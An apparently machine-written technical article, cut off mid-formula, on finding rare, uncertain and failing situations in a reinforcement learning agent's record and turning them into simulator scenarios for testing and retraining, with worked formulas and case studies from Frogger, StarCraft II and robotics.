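# Generating Test and Training Scenarios from a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Failures and Outliers

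## What the method does and why random testing is not enough

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go well by the designer's standard. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. An agent trained this way can do well on nearly every run and still fail badly on a few. Testers can look for those few runs by searching the agent's record for situations that it rarely met, was unsure in, misjudged or failed. They rebuild these situations in a simulator and use them to find more failures and to retrain the agent.

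In a standard exercise called Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) count a run as a failure when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, and as a pass when the agent keeps the pole balanced for 500 steps. The total reward equals the number of steps the run lasts.

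One such run, from a starting situation to an end, is an episode. The learned rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes is its policy. In most current systems a neural network computes the policy, and its output is a probability for each action, say 0.98 for a push to the left and 0.02 for a push to the right. Many agents also compute a value estimate, a prediction of the total future reward from the current situation. The quantity it tries to predict is, in the notation of Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*,

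$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

where π is the policy, s the situation, R_t the reward at step t, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and one point of reward per step, a Cart Pole position from which the pole will stay up for all 500 steps is worth about 99.3. A position from which it will fall after 20 steps is worth about 18.2. The agent has only an estimate of these figures, and the estimate can be wrong.

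A simulator is a program that computes what happens after each action. A scenario is the starting situation and environment settings from which the simulator can run an episode. In Cart Pole, a scenario is only four starting values, which might place the cart 0.9 units off centre and already rolling outward. Lin and colleagues set these values and change nothing after the agent's first move. They confirmed that even the hardest starts have a solution, so a failure there comes from the agent's choices.

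### The steps in order

A tester who works from the agent's record proceeds as follows.

1. Record the agent's interactions. For every step of many episodes, save the observation, the action, the reward, the action probabilities and the value estimate. The agent on record should be the one that will go into use, because a policy in training acts with added noise and under randomized conditions. *BlinkMimic* (2026), a training method for humanoid robots that follow motion clips, keeps a separate count of failures under deployment conditions for this reason. Counts from training pile up on movements that the robot cannot learn under randomization, and they miss movements that fail only in deployment.

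2. Flag the unusual ones: situations that seldom occur, low rewards, evenly split decisions, value estimates that the next step contradicts.

3. Check the flags. Some flagged interactions lead to failures and many do not, and only a comparison with unflagged ones can settle how much a flag is worth.

4. Build scenarios. The tester restores the flagged situation in the simulator and varies it. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), a training system for robots, perturbs the states in which a robot failed, so that a single failure yields several new starting points for corrective practice.

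5. Search for more failures, in particular for novel ones that match nothing in the record. A failure predictor, a model that estimates how likely the agent is to fail in a scenario without running it, can rank thousands of untried scenarios so that the tester runs only the most doubtful.

6. Retrain the agent on the scenarios it fails. Ordinary starting situations usually stay in the mix, as they do in *RICE* (2024), a retraining method that starts some episodes from the steps that mattered most to the agent's success or failure.

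7. Measure again, on ordinary scenarios as well as on hard ones. *F4R* (2026), which reconstructs robots' failures in simulation and retrains on them, reports success rates separately for the original conditions and for the failure conditions met in deployment. An agent could improve on the latter and get worse at its everyday work.

Retraining changes the policy and therefore where the agent fails. The old record no longer applies to the retrained agent, so the tester has to start a new one.

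### Failures, outliers and uncertain decisions

The second and third steps depend on distinguishing failures, outliers and high action uncertainty, each of which can occur without the other two. A failure is an episode that breaks an external rule fixed in advance, for example because the agent falls or collides with something. An outlier is an interaction whose frequency, reward, value or prediction error lies far from the rest of the agent's record, so an outlier for one agent may be common for another. Action uncertainty describes the policy's output in a single situation, and it is high when the policy assigns nearly equal probabilities to the available actions, such as 0.5 and 0.5 in Cart Pole.

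A failure is not always an outlier. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) trained an agent on the video game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river to reach a lilypad. They deliberately gave the agent a bad reward, with a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river and only 5,000 for reaching a lilypad. It learned to stay out of the water even though that meant losing. In 2,000 test games it lost all three lives every time, 3,604 lives to cars, 2,396 to the limit on moves and none to the river. Counting lost games reveals the problem, but looking for unusual outcomes does not, because this agent always loses. A measure of uncertainty will also miss the problem if the policy puts nearly all its probability on the step that leads to the loss.

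The same paper uses a maze to show that rare situations can be harmless. Some corners are hard to reach and irrelevant to finding the way out, so the agent seldom enters them and a frequency count flags them. If the agent strays into one, turns back without hesitation and finishes the maze, the visit is an outlier but not a failure.

Uncertainty alone may mean only that the agent's choice does not matter. For example, an agent crossing an open room might pass a pillar on the left or right with equal probability and reach the other side every time. Training often encourages such even splits. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) uses entropy regularisation, a term in the training objective that favours spread-out action probabilities. The aim is a policy that acts purposefully in critical states and more randomly in others.

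The three can also coincide. In their paper on *SPHINX*, a system that generates difficult scenes for driving models, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose choice of steering direction was uncertain. It moved slightly left in each frame but did not turn far enough to miss an oncoming car. But they also list overconfident acceleration as a possible cause of a collision, which a search for uncertain decisions would miss.

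### What random testing misses

Why not simply run the agent on scenarios drawn at random, in the proportions in which they will occur in use, and count the failures? For an agent that fails often this is the right thing to do, and the share of failed episodes is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. The difficulty comes with agents that fail rarely. If the agent fails with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance that N of them show no failure at all is

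$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) applies the same expression to a different problem. There, random play-throughs are meant to catch errors in a program's model of a game, but they easily miss a rule that seldom comes into play.

The formula also gives the number of clean episodes a tester needs. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit ε, an agent that fails at exactly the rate ε must have at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. This requires N to be at least ln(20)/ε, or about 3/ε. With only 1/ε episodes, the confidence is about 63%. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, put the requirement at 1/ε or more. Their example is a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million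 test miles without a crash to be reasonably sure that its car is worth deploying, and about 300 million to be 95% confident.

Their own experiments took less computation, but still a lot. In one, the agent controlled a simulated humanoid body and earned reward for standing. Each scenario was a starting pose, and any fall counted as a failure. They trained five such agents for fewer than 300,000 episodes each, and the median agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. The table applies the formula to that rate.

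| Random test episodes | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 50,000 | 63% |
| 110,000 | 37% |
| 220,000 | 13.5% |
| 300,000 | 6.5% |
| 330,000 | 5% |

Ten thousand random tests of an agent that does sometimes fall over would find no falls eleven times out of twelve. A test as long as the whole of training would still miss the problem about once in fifteen attempts. (An appendix to the paper puts the chance of a clean result after 2/p episodes, where p is the chance of failure per episode, at over 50%, but the paper's own formula gives e⁻², the 13.5% in the table.) Random testing took an average of 77 hours of computing time to find the median agent's first failure.

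Rare failures also make it hard to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of a humanoid agent during training and used random testing to look for the most reliable one. In that test, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the results could not rank those 36. When the researchers ran 160,000 episodes for each version, all but two of the 50 failed at least once, so at least 34 of the 36 had avoided failure only because the shorter test had too few episodes. The longer test took 8 million episodes and 231 days of processor time, for one task in a simulator.

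A guided search can do worse than random testing when its signal does not vary among the runs that pass. Lin and colleagues tested four agents on four tasks, choosing agents that failed in fewer than 500 of 100,000 random tests. The actual counts ranged from 56 to 226, the highest being the Cart Pole agent's. Every run that this agent passed earned exactly 500 points, even if the pole had nearly fallen. Its average reward would have been 498.9 even if every failed run had earned nothing. Three search methods that rely on reward needed roughly 1,600 to 2,300 tests on average to find this agent's first failure, while random testing needed 492. All three did better than random testing on Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and a slower success earns less.

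### Two lines of research

The signals in an agent's record come from explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. Sequeira and Gervasio used data that an agent already collects to find which situations were frequent or rare, where its decisions were certain or uncertain, and where its value estimate reached a local high or low. They showed people short video clips around those moments to test whether viewers could judge how good three Frogger agents were, and 77 people gave usable answers. No single kind of moment worked for every agent. Viewers who saw only rare moments or only low-value ones tended to think that all the agents failed equally. Sequeira and colleagues later extended the signals to agents built on neural networks and proposed using them to identify where an agent needs more training or direct help from a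 person.

Rare-event testing starts with a definition of failure and searches for starting situations that lead to it, whether or not they look odd to a person. Statisticians developed its methods to estimate the probability of events that ordinary sampling almost never produces, and Uesato and colleagues adapted them to trained agents. One of their simpler procedures reruns the starting situations that led to failures during training, most recent first. For the median humanoid agent, this found a failure after about 10,000 episodes instead of 110,000. For one of the five humanoid agents it found none, because that agent had learned to handle every recorded case but was still unsafe in others. The procedure did not help in a driving task.

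Recorded failures can make useful scenarios, but not reliably. It is harder to show that rare or uncertain moments that did not end in failure are useful. Sequeira and Gervasio write that their analyses make no direct assertions about problems in a policy and prescribe no specific intervention. Their experiment measured what viewers understood, not whether an agent improved, so turning their signals into scenarios needs separate evidence. *RICE* provides some evidence for retraining from influential steps, but a step can influence the outcome without being rare or uncertain. Do and colleagues come closest to the whole procedure. They combine uncertainty with other signs of weakness to generate driving scenes, discard infeasible ones, retrain and test again. However, their driving models learned largely by imitating recorded driving, and the test scenes were critical ones produced by the scenario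 generators under comparison. Success on such scenes does not show how often a reinforcement learning agent would fail in ordinary use.

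## Recording an agent's interactions and picking out the unusual ones

Every signal that flags an interaction is calculated from the agent's record, so a tester has to decide what to save before the first episode. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of unusual situations, represents an episode as a series of steps, each containing the observed state, the action, the reward, the next state and a marker for whether the episode ended. Some signals need more data than this, and so does restarting the simulator from a flagged moment.

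| What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Observation and next observation | Visit counts, novelty scores, checks on transitions |
| Action commanded and action executed | Separating a bad decision from a faulty motor |
| Probability of every action | Action uncertainty |
| Value estimate, and the estimated value of each action if the agent computes one | Low points of value, temporal-difference error, gap between best and worst action |
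| Reward | Reward outliers, temporal-difference error |
| How the episode ended: success, failure or time limit | Labelling failures, correcting the error on the last step |
| Simulator state | Restarting from the flagged moment |
| Random seed, and versions of the policy, environment and software | Reproducing the episode |

An agent's observation often doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the situation. Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger agents observed only what was visible in each of four directions, such as a car, a log or water. Many arrangements of the traffic produce the same four readings, so a tester who saved only those could not restore the game's exact state. Reproducing a situation can also require the random seed, the number from which the simulator generates its random events. In a StarCraft II task built by Sequeira and colleagues, the enemy sometimes receives reinforcements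 at a random step, and a rerun with a different seed might leave them out.

The action an agent executes can differ from the one its policy chose. Mittag and colleagues simulate a stuck actuator, which repeats an old action whatever the policy commands, and they save the commanded and executed actions separately. If they saved only the commanded action, a mechanical fault would look like a strange response from the environment.

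### Recording during training or afterwards

A record made only after training omits how the agent came to behave as it does. One signal in the appendix to Sequeira and Gervasio's paper depends on that history, because it flags situations that the agent last met in the first 40% of its recorded time. It flagged two situations for the best Frogger agent and 16 for the one with the excessive penalty for drowning, because that agent had quickly learned to avoid jumping on logs. A record that starts after training might contain few or none of these situations, and the tester would have no sign that the agent had ever met them.

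Recording only during training has a different drawback, because the action counts mix early exploration with the choices of the finished policy. Suppose an agent pushed left 600 times and right 400 times in the same situation. The finished policy might still use both actions there, or the agent might have tried them equally often over the first 800 visits and then pushed left on each of the last 200. A tester can tell the two cases apart by recording both during and after training and labelling each step with the version of the policy that produced it.

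### The signals and what they miss

The simplest way to find unusual interactions is to count how often each one occurs. For a task with a limited number of distinct situations, the record gives n(s), the number of visits to situation s; n(s, a), the number of times the agent chose action a there; and n(s, a, s′), the number of times situation s′ followed. A low n(s) indicates a rare situation, and a low n(s, a, s′) indicates a rare consequence, even if the agent has been in situation s thousands of times. Counts do not distinguish places the agent avoids because it once died there from places that are merely out of the way, and they give no information about situations that never occurred.

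The usual measure of action uncertainty is normalised entropy:

$$H(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here N is the number of available actions and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a. Dividing by ln N keeps the result between 0 and 1 for any number of actions. With four actions, equal probabilities of 0.25 give exactly 1. For probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum is about 0.168, and dividing by ln 4, or 1.386, gives about 0.12. If an algorithm supplies no probabilities, the tester can estimate them as n(s, a)/n(s). But a neural network can give one action a probability of 0.97 in a situation unlike anything in its training, and the entropy will be as low as in a situation the agent has mastered.

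The value estimate gives several signals. Sequeira and Gervasio call a situation a local minimum if its value is no higher than that of any situation that followed it in the record:

$$V(s) \le V(s') \quad \text{for every observed successor } s'$$

The agent estimates that any move from such a situation is at least as good as staying. This often indicates trouble, but the minima of the best Frogger agent included the restart position, which comes up both after a lost life and after a frog safely reaches a lilypad. Errors in the estimates can also misplace the minima. The agent with the drowning penalty gave its highest value to a position with water ahead and a car behind, and its minima may be just as misplaced.

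The definition requires a table of successors, which a tester cannot compile when situations hardly ever repeat. For such tasks Sequeira and colleagues measure how fast the value estimate is changing:

$$G(t) = \sin\left(\arctan\left(\rho\,\frac{dV}{dt}\right)\right), \qquad \rho = 100$$

The method first rescales all values in the record to lie between 0 and 1, then estimates the slope from the latest few steps. A fall of 0.01 per step gives a score of −0.71, and a fall of 0.05 gives −0.98. Steeper falls all score close to −1, so the slope itself is better for ranking the worst drops.

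Reward outliers are situation-action pairs whose average reward lies far from the overall average:

$$\left|\hat{R}(s,a) - \bar{r}\right| > \lambda\sigma$$

where R̂(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in situation s, r̄ is the average over the whole record, σ is the standard deviation and λ sets how far is far. Value outliers follow the same rule, with the estimated value of the action, Q(s, a), in place of the reward. For the Frogger agents, Sequeira and Gervasio set λ to 2.5 for rewards and 2 for values. Averaging can hide the event that a tester is looking for. If an action earns 0 on 99 visits and −200 on one, its average is −2, which will not stand out in a game where every ordinary step costs a point. Applying the rule to single steps avoids this.

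The temporal-difference error compares the value before a step with the outcome one step later:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

If the value estimate is 10 before the step, the reward is 0, the value afterwards is 2 and the discount γ is 0.99, then δ = 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 10 = −8.02. The step turned out about eight points worse than estimated. The agent may have made a mistake or been unlucky, or the estimate of 10 may have been too high from the start, and we can't tell which from δ alone. Large positive errors can also be worth flagging, since they show that the agent undervalued a situation. If the value estimate has already fallen to match a coming failure, the failure itself produces no error.

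Time limits can produce misleading errors. When the pole falls in Cart Pole, the agent can earn no more reward, so the calculation correctly sets the next state's value to zero. An episode also ends when it reaches its 500th step, with the pole still upright. If the calculation uses zero there too, a value estimate of 90 and a last reward of 1 give an error of −89, even though the agent succeeded.

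Prediction outliers, from the appendix of the same 2020 paper, apply the outlier rule to errors averaged over many visits. For each situation and action, the agent keeps a running average of

$$\Delta Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)$$

and the tester flags pairs whose average is unusually high or low. These are situations that are hard to learn or that depend heavily on chance. Because the errors have signs, a situation that is eight points better than predicted half the time and eight points worse the other half averages zero and escapes notice. A small error is also no sign of a good agent. The average was 270 for the best Frogger agent and 30 for the one that lost every game.

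The last of these signals measures how much a choice matters. For an agent that estimates the value of each action, it is the gap between the best and the worst:

$$\max_{a} Q(s,a) - \min_{a} Q(s,a)$$

HIGHLIGHTS used the gap between the highest and lowest action values in a state to choose video clips of an agent playing Pacman. One very bad action is enough to make this gap large. With action values of 10, 9, 9 and −50, the gap is 60, even though the choice matters little to an agent that never takes the fourth action. Other researchers, whose work Sequeira and Gervasio describe, looked for critical states, in which one action is much better than all the others. A state with these four values would not be critical, because the best action is only slightly better than the next two.

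For agents that have action probabilities but no action values, Sequeira and colleagues substitute 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. They suggest that this might help identify an action that the policy strongly avoids, but the formula does not include the lowest probability. For example, probabilities of 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 and 0 score −0.98, almost the minimum of −1, even though the policy never takes the fourth action.

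### When situations never repeat

Counting breaks down when the agent observes camera images or continuous measurements, because almost every observation is then new and has a count of zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replace the count with a pseudo-count. They train a density model, which assigns a probability to any observation x on the basis of those it has processed so far. Let ρ be the probability of x now, and ρ′ its probability after the model has processed x once more. The pseudo-count is

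$$\hat{N}(x) = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If one more example raises the probability from 0.0200 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because one example makes little difference to a model that has already processed many similar ones. When the probabilities are small, the formula is approximately ρ/(ρ′ − ρ). *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an introduction to methods that reward agents for exploring, gives the same approximation.

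Bellemare and colleagues tried the pseudo-count on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. By the end of the trial, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts ranked the two positions correctly, but they were only a fraction of the true counts and in a different ratio. A tester can therefore use pseudo-counts to rank situations, but not to tell how many times each one occurred. The far side's pseudo-count also rose slightly while the chicken stayed at the start, because the two scenes look much the same. A dangerous scene that closely resembles a common one could look familiar for the same reason.

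Random network distillation needs no density model. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) uses one neural network with fixed random weights, the target, and trains a second, the predictor, to reproduce the target's output on the agent's observations. The novelty score is the squared difference between their outputs,

$$\left\lVert \Phi^{T}(s) - \Phi^{P}(s) \right\rVert^{2}$$

and it should be larger for observations unlike those in the predictor's training data. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the predictor's error on one digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. A powerful enough predictor, however, could learn to match the target on every input, and then nothing would look new. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this fading of the signal as a serious drawback, along with the method's dependence on how the random network is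 initialised. Both problems are milder for a tester with a fixed record than for an agent that keeps learning. The tester can train the predictor on one set of episodes, stop, score a second set, and repeat the procedure with several random targets.

A further option is to train several models to predict the next observation, each on a different sample of the record, and to measure how far they disagree. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, a software toolkit for analysing agents, define familiarity as

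$$F(t) = 1 - \frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} d\left(\hat{s}^{\,i}_{t+1}, \hat{s}^{\,j}_{t+1}\right)$$

where K is the number of models and d is the distance between two of their predictions. The models agree where they had plenty of data. They can also agree on the same wrong prediction, in which case the score shows nothing amiss.

All of these methods except the last judge each situation by itself. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, note that researchers have not agreed on what counts as out of distribution, or unlike the training data, in reinforcement learning. They propose judging transitions instead, and define a transition as out of distribution if its probability in use differs from its probability in training. By this definition, two ordinary situations in a row can be an anomaly if the agent's action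 should not have led from the first to the second.

Mittag and colleagues compared both kinds of detector on LunarLander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes, then introduced nine kinds of fault, with 20 episodes for each. The score in the table is the probability that a step with a fault ranks above a step from a normal run at the same points in the episode, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

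| Detector | What makes a step unusual | Main weakness | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model | The next state is far from every predicted one | Needs a well-fitted model | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | Recent steps have odd averages, slopes or ranges | Depends on the features and window chosen | 0.839 |
| Kernel density | Few recorded points lie nearby | Degrades with many measurements | 0.730 |
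| Ensemble disagreement | Several models predict different next states | Disagreement is not a probability | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | A network that compresses normal data restores the step badly | May restore unusual data well | 0.705 |
| Mahalanobis distance | The step is far from the average, allowing for normal spread | Assumes a roughly elliptical cloud of data | 0.649 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar stretches of an episode drift apart quickly | Sensitive to noise and short records | 0.539 |
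| Cumulative sum | Small deviations add up over time | Misses isolated events | 0.495 |

The transition model samples several predictions of the next state and takes the distance to the closest one:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\right\rVert^2$$

where m numbers the models and k the samples from each. The Mahalanobis distance is simpler to compute and needs only the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the normal data:

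$$z_t = (x_t-\mu)^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x_t-\mu)$$

with a small λI to keep the inverse stable. For two unrelated measurements, one of them two standard deviations from its mean and the other one, the distance is about 4 + 1 = 5.

No detector was best for every fault. Kernel density scored highest on a stuck engine control (0.919), and time-series features were nearly perfect on noisy or missing sensor readings. All eight detectors had trouble with delayed observations, where the best score was 0.697. A delayed reading is normal except that it arrives late, so a method that looks at single states cannot detect it. The Lyapunov detector seemed good until the researchers compared steps at the same time in the episode, because its score differed between early and late steps even in normal runs. A tester who ignored this would flag the end of every episode. The benchmark used a single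 agent and artificial faults, so it measures how well a method detects a changed environment rather than how well it finds situations that the agent handles badly.

### Choosing which moments to keep

A record of 1,000 episodes may yield thousands of flagged steps. The tester can keep all those beyond a fixed threshold or only the k most extreme. Sequeira and Gervasio used thresholds to describe their Frogger agents, including at most 150 visits for a rare situation and a normalised entropy of at least 0.85 for an uncertain one. The best agent had eight rare situations and the one that feared water had 35. A threshold makes such comparisons possible, but it has to suit the length of the record. If the tester doubles the number of episodes, a situation with 100 visits will have about 200 and no longer count as rare, although it is no more common than before. Taking the top k fixes the amount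 of work in advance, but it returns k moments even if the agent's record contains nothing unusual.

Either way, the list can fill up with copies of one event. If an agent hesitates for 20 steps in front of the same obstacle, those steps may take the first 20 places. For their video summaries, Sequeira and Gervasio added a diversity rule. Once the list holds k moments and another candidate arrives, they consider the k + 1 moments together and keep the k that maximise

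$$\max_{i \ne j} d(s_i,s_j) \times \min_{i \ne j} d(s_i,s_j)$$

where d is a distance between 0 and 1, based for example on how different two situations look or how far apart in time they occurred. Take a list of three in which two moments are nearly identical, at a distance of 0.02, and the third is 0.8 from both. The product is 0.016. If a candidate replaces one of the twins and lies 0.5 and 0.4 from the remaining two, the product rises to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the candidate goes in. The formula does not include the strength of the signal, so a mildly unusual moment can displace a very unusual one. A tester who cares about severity could first discard the weak flags and apply the rule to the rest.

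Each clip also includes an equal number of steps before and after the flagged moment. The earlier steps are useful for testing as well as viewing, because the agent may have no good action left by the time a signal peaks.

### The StarCraft II study

Sequeira and colleagues applied five of these signals to an agent in a combat task in the video game StarCraft II. The agent commands a small force at the bottom of a map and has to destroy the enemy's main building at the top. Guarded buildings stand in the two side lanes. Capturing a factory usually brings tanks as reinforcements, and capturing a starport usually brings aircraft called Banshees. Banshees can fly over obstacles, and the enemy has no defence against aircraft at the main building. The obstacles, the number of enemies and the agent's starting infantry (Marines and Marauders) vary at random. In 1,000 episodes after training, the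 agent destroyed the main building in 36%, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%.

The five signals were the value estimate, its slope, the temporal-difference error, the gap between the two most probable actions, and confidence. Confidence is 1 − 2H, which ranges from −1 for an even split to 1 for complete certainty. The agent gives separate orders to four types of unit, so confidence and the gap each have four scores and an average, for a total of 13 series per episode.

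The researchers then grouped the episodes using only these series, with no information about what had happened in the game. They measured the difference between two episodes by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the series in time so that similar parts line up even if one episode unfolds more slowly. A clustering algorithm started with each episode in its own group and repeatedly merged the closest groups. The researchers chose the number of groups using a score that is high when episodes are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The best result had eight groups, but one contained a single episode, so they analysed the second-best, which had seven. That single episode would have been a good one for a tester to look at first, because it resembled no other.

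| What typically happened | Mean value | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marauders attack a building and fail | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Marauders win tanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 |
| Marines attack the main building if it is open and unguarded, or die attacking a side building | −0.39 | 0.31 |
| Marines win tanks and die in a second attack; tanks wander | −0.69 | −0.26 |
| Marines win Banshees, which destroy the main building | 0.04 | 0.36 |
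| The same, but all the Marines die (three episodes) | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Marines capture both side buildings, win tanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 |

The groups divided mainly by starting troops. All three groups in which the agent won tanks had low value and low confidence, and the replays showed it wandering about afterwards. It had apparently not learned what tanks are for. The overall success rate of 36% would not have revealed this problem, which gives a tester a specific kind of situation to examine. The other signals were less informative here. Confidence was nearly as high in the group where Marines often died attacking a side building as in the main Banshee group. The paper concludes from the temporal-difference error that the agent clearly over- or underestimated some situations, but the group averages range only from −0.01 to 0.01, where 1 is the whole range of rewards. Averaging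 over an episode can easily cancel a few large errors.

To find out which parts of the game affected a signal, the researchers trained a separate model to predict it from 529 readable features, such as the number of enemy units, their health and their distance. They then used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction into a positive or negative share for each feature. If the model predicted a confidence of 0.6 on average and −0.2 at some step, the shares would add up to −0.8, and the features with the largest negative shares would be those most associated with the drop.

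Across the whole record, the value estimate depended most on the distance to the main building, the health of the two forces and whether the agent was attacking. To examine individual moments, the researchers used the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the data, to pick out extreme steps. In one episode, the agent's confidence in ordering the Banshees fell suddenly around step 85. Both SHAP and the replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from the main building, which they normally attack alone, while the ground troops were engaging enemy Marauders. Other episodes with very low confidence showed similar patterns.

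The shares explain the separate model's prediction, and they are only as good as that model. For the slope of the value and for the temporal-difference error, the models predicted too poorly to use, so the researchers could not trace those two signals to anything in the game. The accuracy of the others may be somewhat flattering, because the researchers split the data at random by step, and neighbouring steps of one episode could fall on both sides. (The paper counts about 1.3 million training steps, although 1,000 episodes with a mean length of 160 steps contain only 160,000.)

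A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, is a simpler way to connect behaviour with conditions. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, trained one to predict whether an agent would reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid while an opponent chased it. Using human-readable features of the starting position, the tree was correct in 87% of episodes. Its balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, was only 66%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it was much weaker on the less common outcome. To explain the agent's tactics along the way, Acharya and colleagues also needed an expert to define milestones, such as reaching a fuel pod.

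### The 2023 toolkit

Sequeira and Gervasio extended the StarCraft study in 2023 with two more agents, one that plays the bat-and-ball game Breakout and one that controls Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They added a version of confidence for continuous actions, as well as the familiarity score and a measure of how much chance affects an action's outcome. This last measure applies to agents that predict a range of possible returns instead of a single value. It is highest when the predicted returns are spread evenly over the range and lowest when the agent is certain of one return. But a prediction split evenly between the best and worst possible returns also gets the lowest score, so a tester who relied on the measure would miss the riskiest actions.

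The Hopper agent performed very well, yet its average confidence was −0.8. Its confidence in controlling the foot rose as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect. A tester who selected the most uncertain steps would therefore collect harmless mid-air steps. Weighting uncertainty by the difference between the estimated values of the best and worst actions would remove many of them, if those estimates are accurate.

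Many of the 1,000 Breakout episodes, each ending with a lost life, were near-duplicates. Without a diversity rule, a tester's list could easily be filled with repeats of the same lost life. The researchers divided the episodes into five groups by the average of each signal. In one group, all 63 episodes ended after 166 steps with the same score, when the ball bounced off to the right near the bottom of the screen. In another, all 70 lasted 740 steps.

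Neither the 2022 study nor the 2023 extension included a user study, and Sequeira and colleagues call their experiments a necessary first step towards identifying what the signals can reveal. They suggest an operator could keep ground troops out of fights when Banshees are available, or retrain the agent with a reward that discourages such fights, but they tried neither.

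## Checking whether unusual interactions point to real weaknesses

A flagged interaction doesn't always point to a weakness, because the agent may handle it well. The agent may also fail in situations that no signal flags. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had a two-armed robot stand a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill with a towel. The robot had learned from human demonstrations in which the towel was always white or grey. One of the policies succeeded in 41 of 50 runs (82%) with those towels and in 26 of 50 (52%) with a green one. It therefore succeeded in 26 runs with an unfamiliar towel colour and failed in 9 with a familiar one.

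| | Run failed | Run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Green towel (unusual) | 24 | 26 |
| White or grey towel (ordinary) | 9 | 41 |

The green towel made failure more than twice as likely, so it points to a weakness. But just over half of the unusual runs succeeded, and nine of the 33 failures happened with an ordinary towel. Using equal numbers of runs with green and ordinary towels also makes the flag look more useful than it would be in practice. If only one towel in a hundred were green, about 97% of the failures would involve ordinary towels, and a tester who examined only unusual runs would miss them.

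### Inexperience, chance and evenly split actions

An agent can be uncertain because it lacks experience (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome depends on chance (aleatoric uncertainty). More training can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. In the StarCraft II task, for example, no amount of training would let the agent predict the step at which the enemy's random reinforcements will arrive. A tester looking for situations to use in retraining mainly wants those where the agent lacks experience.

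Action entropy doesn't reliably measure either kind. It can be high because several actions are equally good, as for the agent that could pass a pillar on either side. It can also be low when the outcome depends heavily on chance. An agent that must bet on one of two outcomes, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, should always choose the more likely one. Its action entropy is then zero, although it loses 40% of the time.

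Entropy also depends on how much randomness the designer builds into the agent. The Frogger agents chose their actions by the softmax rule,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\beta}}$$

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of an action and the temperature β sets how random the choice is. Sequeira and Gervasio lowered β from about 20 at the start of training to 0.05 at the end. Take two actions with estimated values of 10 and 9. At a temperature of 20, the agent picks the better action 51% of the time, and its normalised entropy is almost 1. At 0.05 it picks that action practically every time, and the entropy is almost 0, although its estimates have not changed. The study counted actions over training and testing together, so some of its "uncertain" moments may reflect this deliberate randomness.

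Training several copies of the agent from different random seeds helps to separate the causes. If π̄ is the average of the K copies' action probabilities, their disagreement is

$$D(s) = H(\bar{\pi}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(\pi_k)$$

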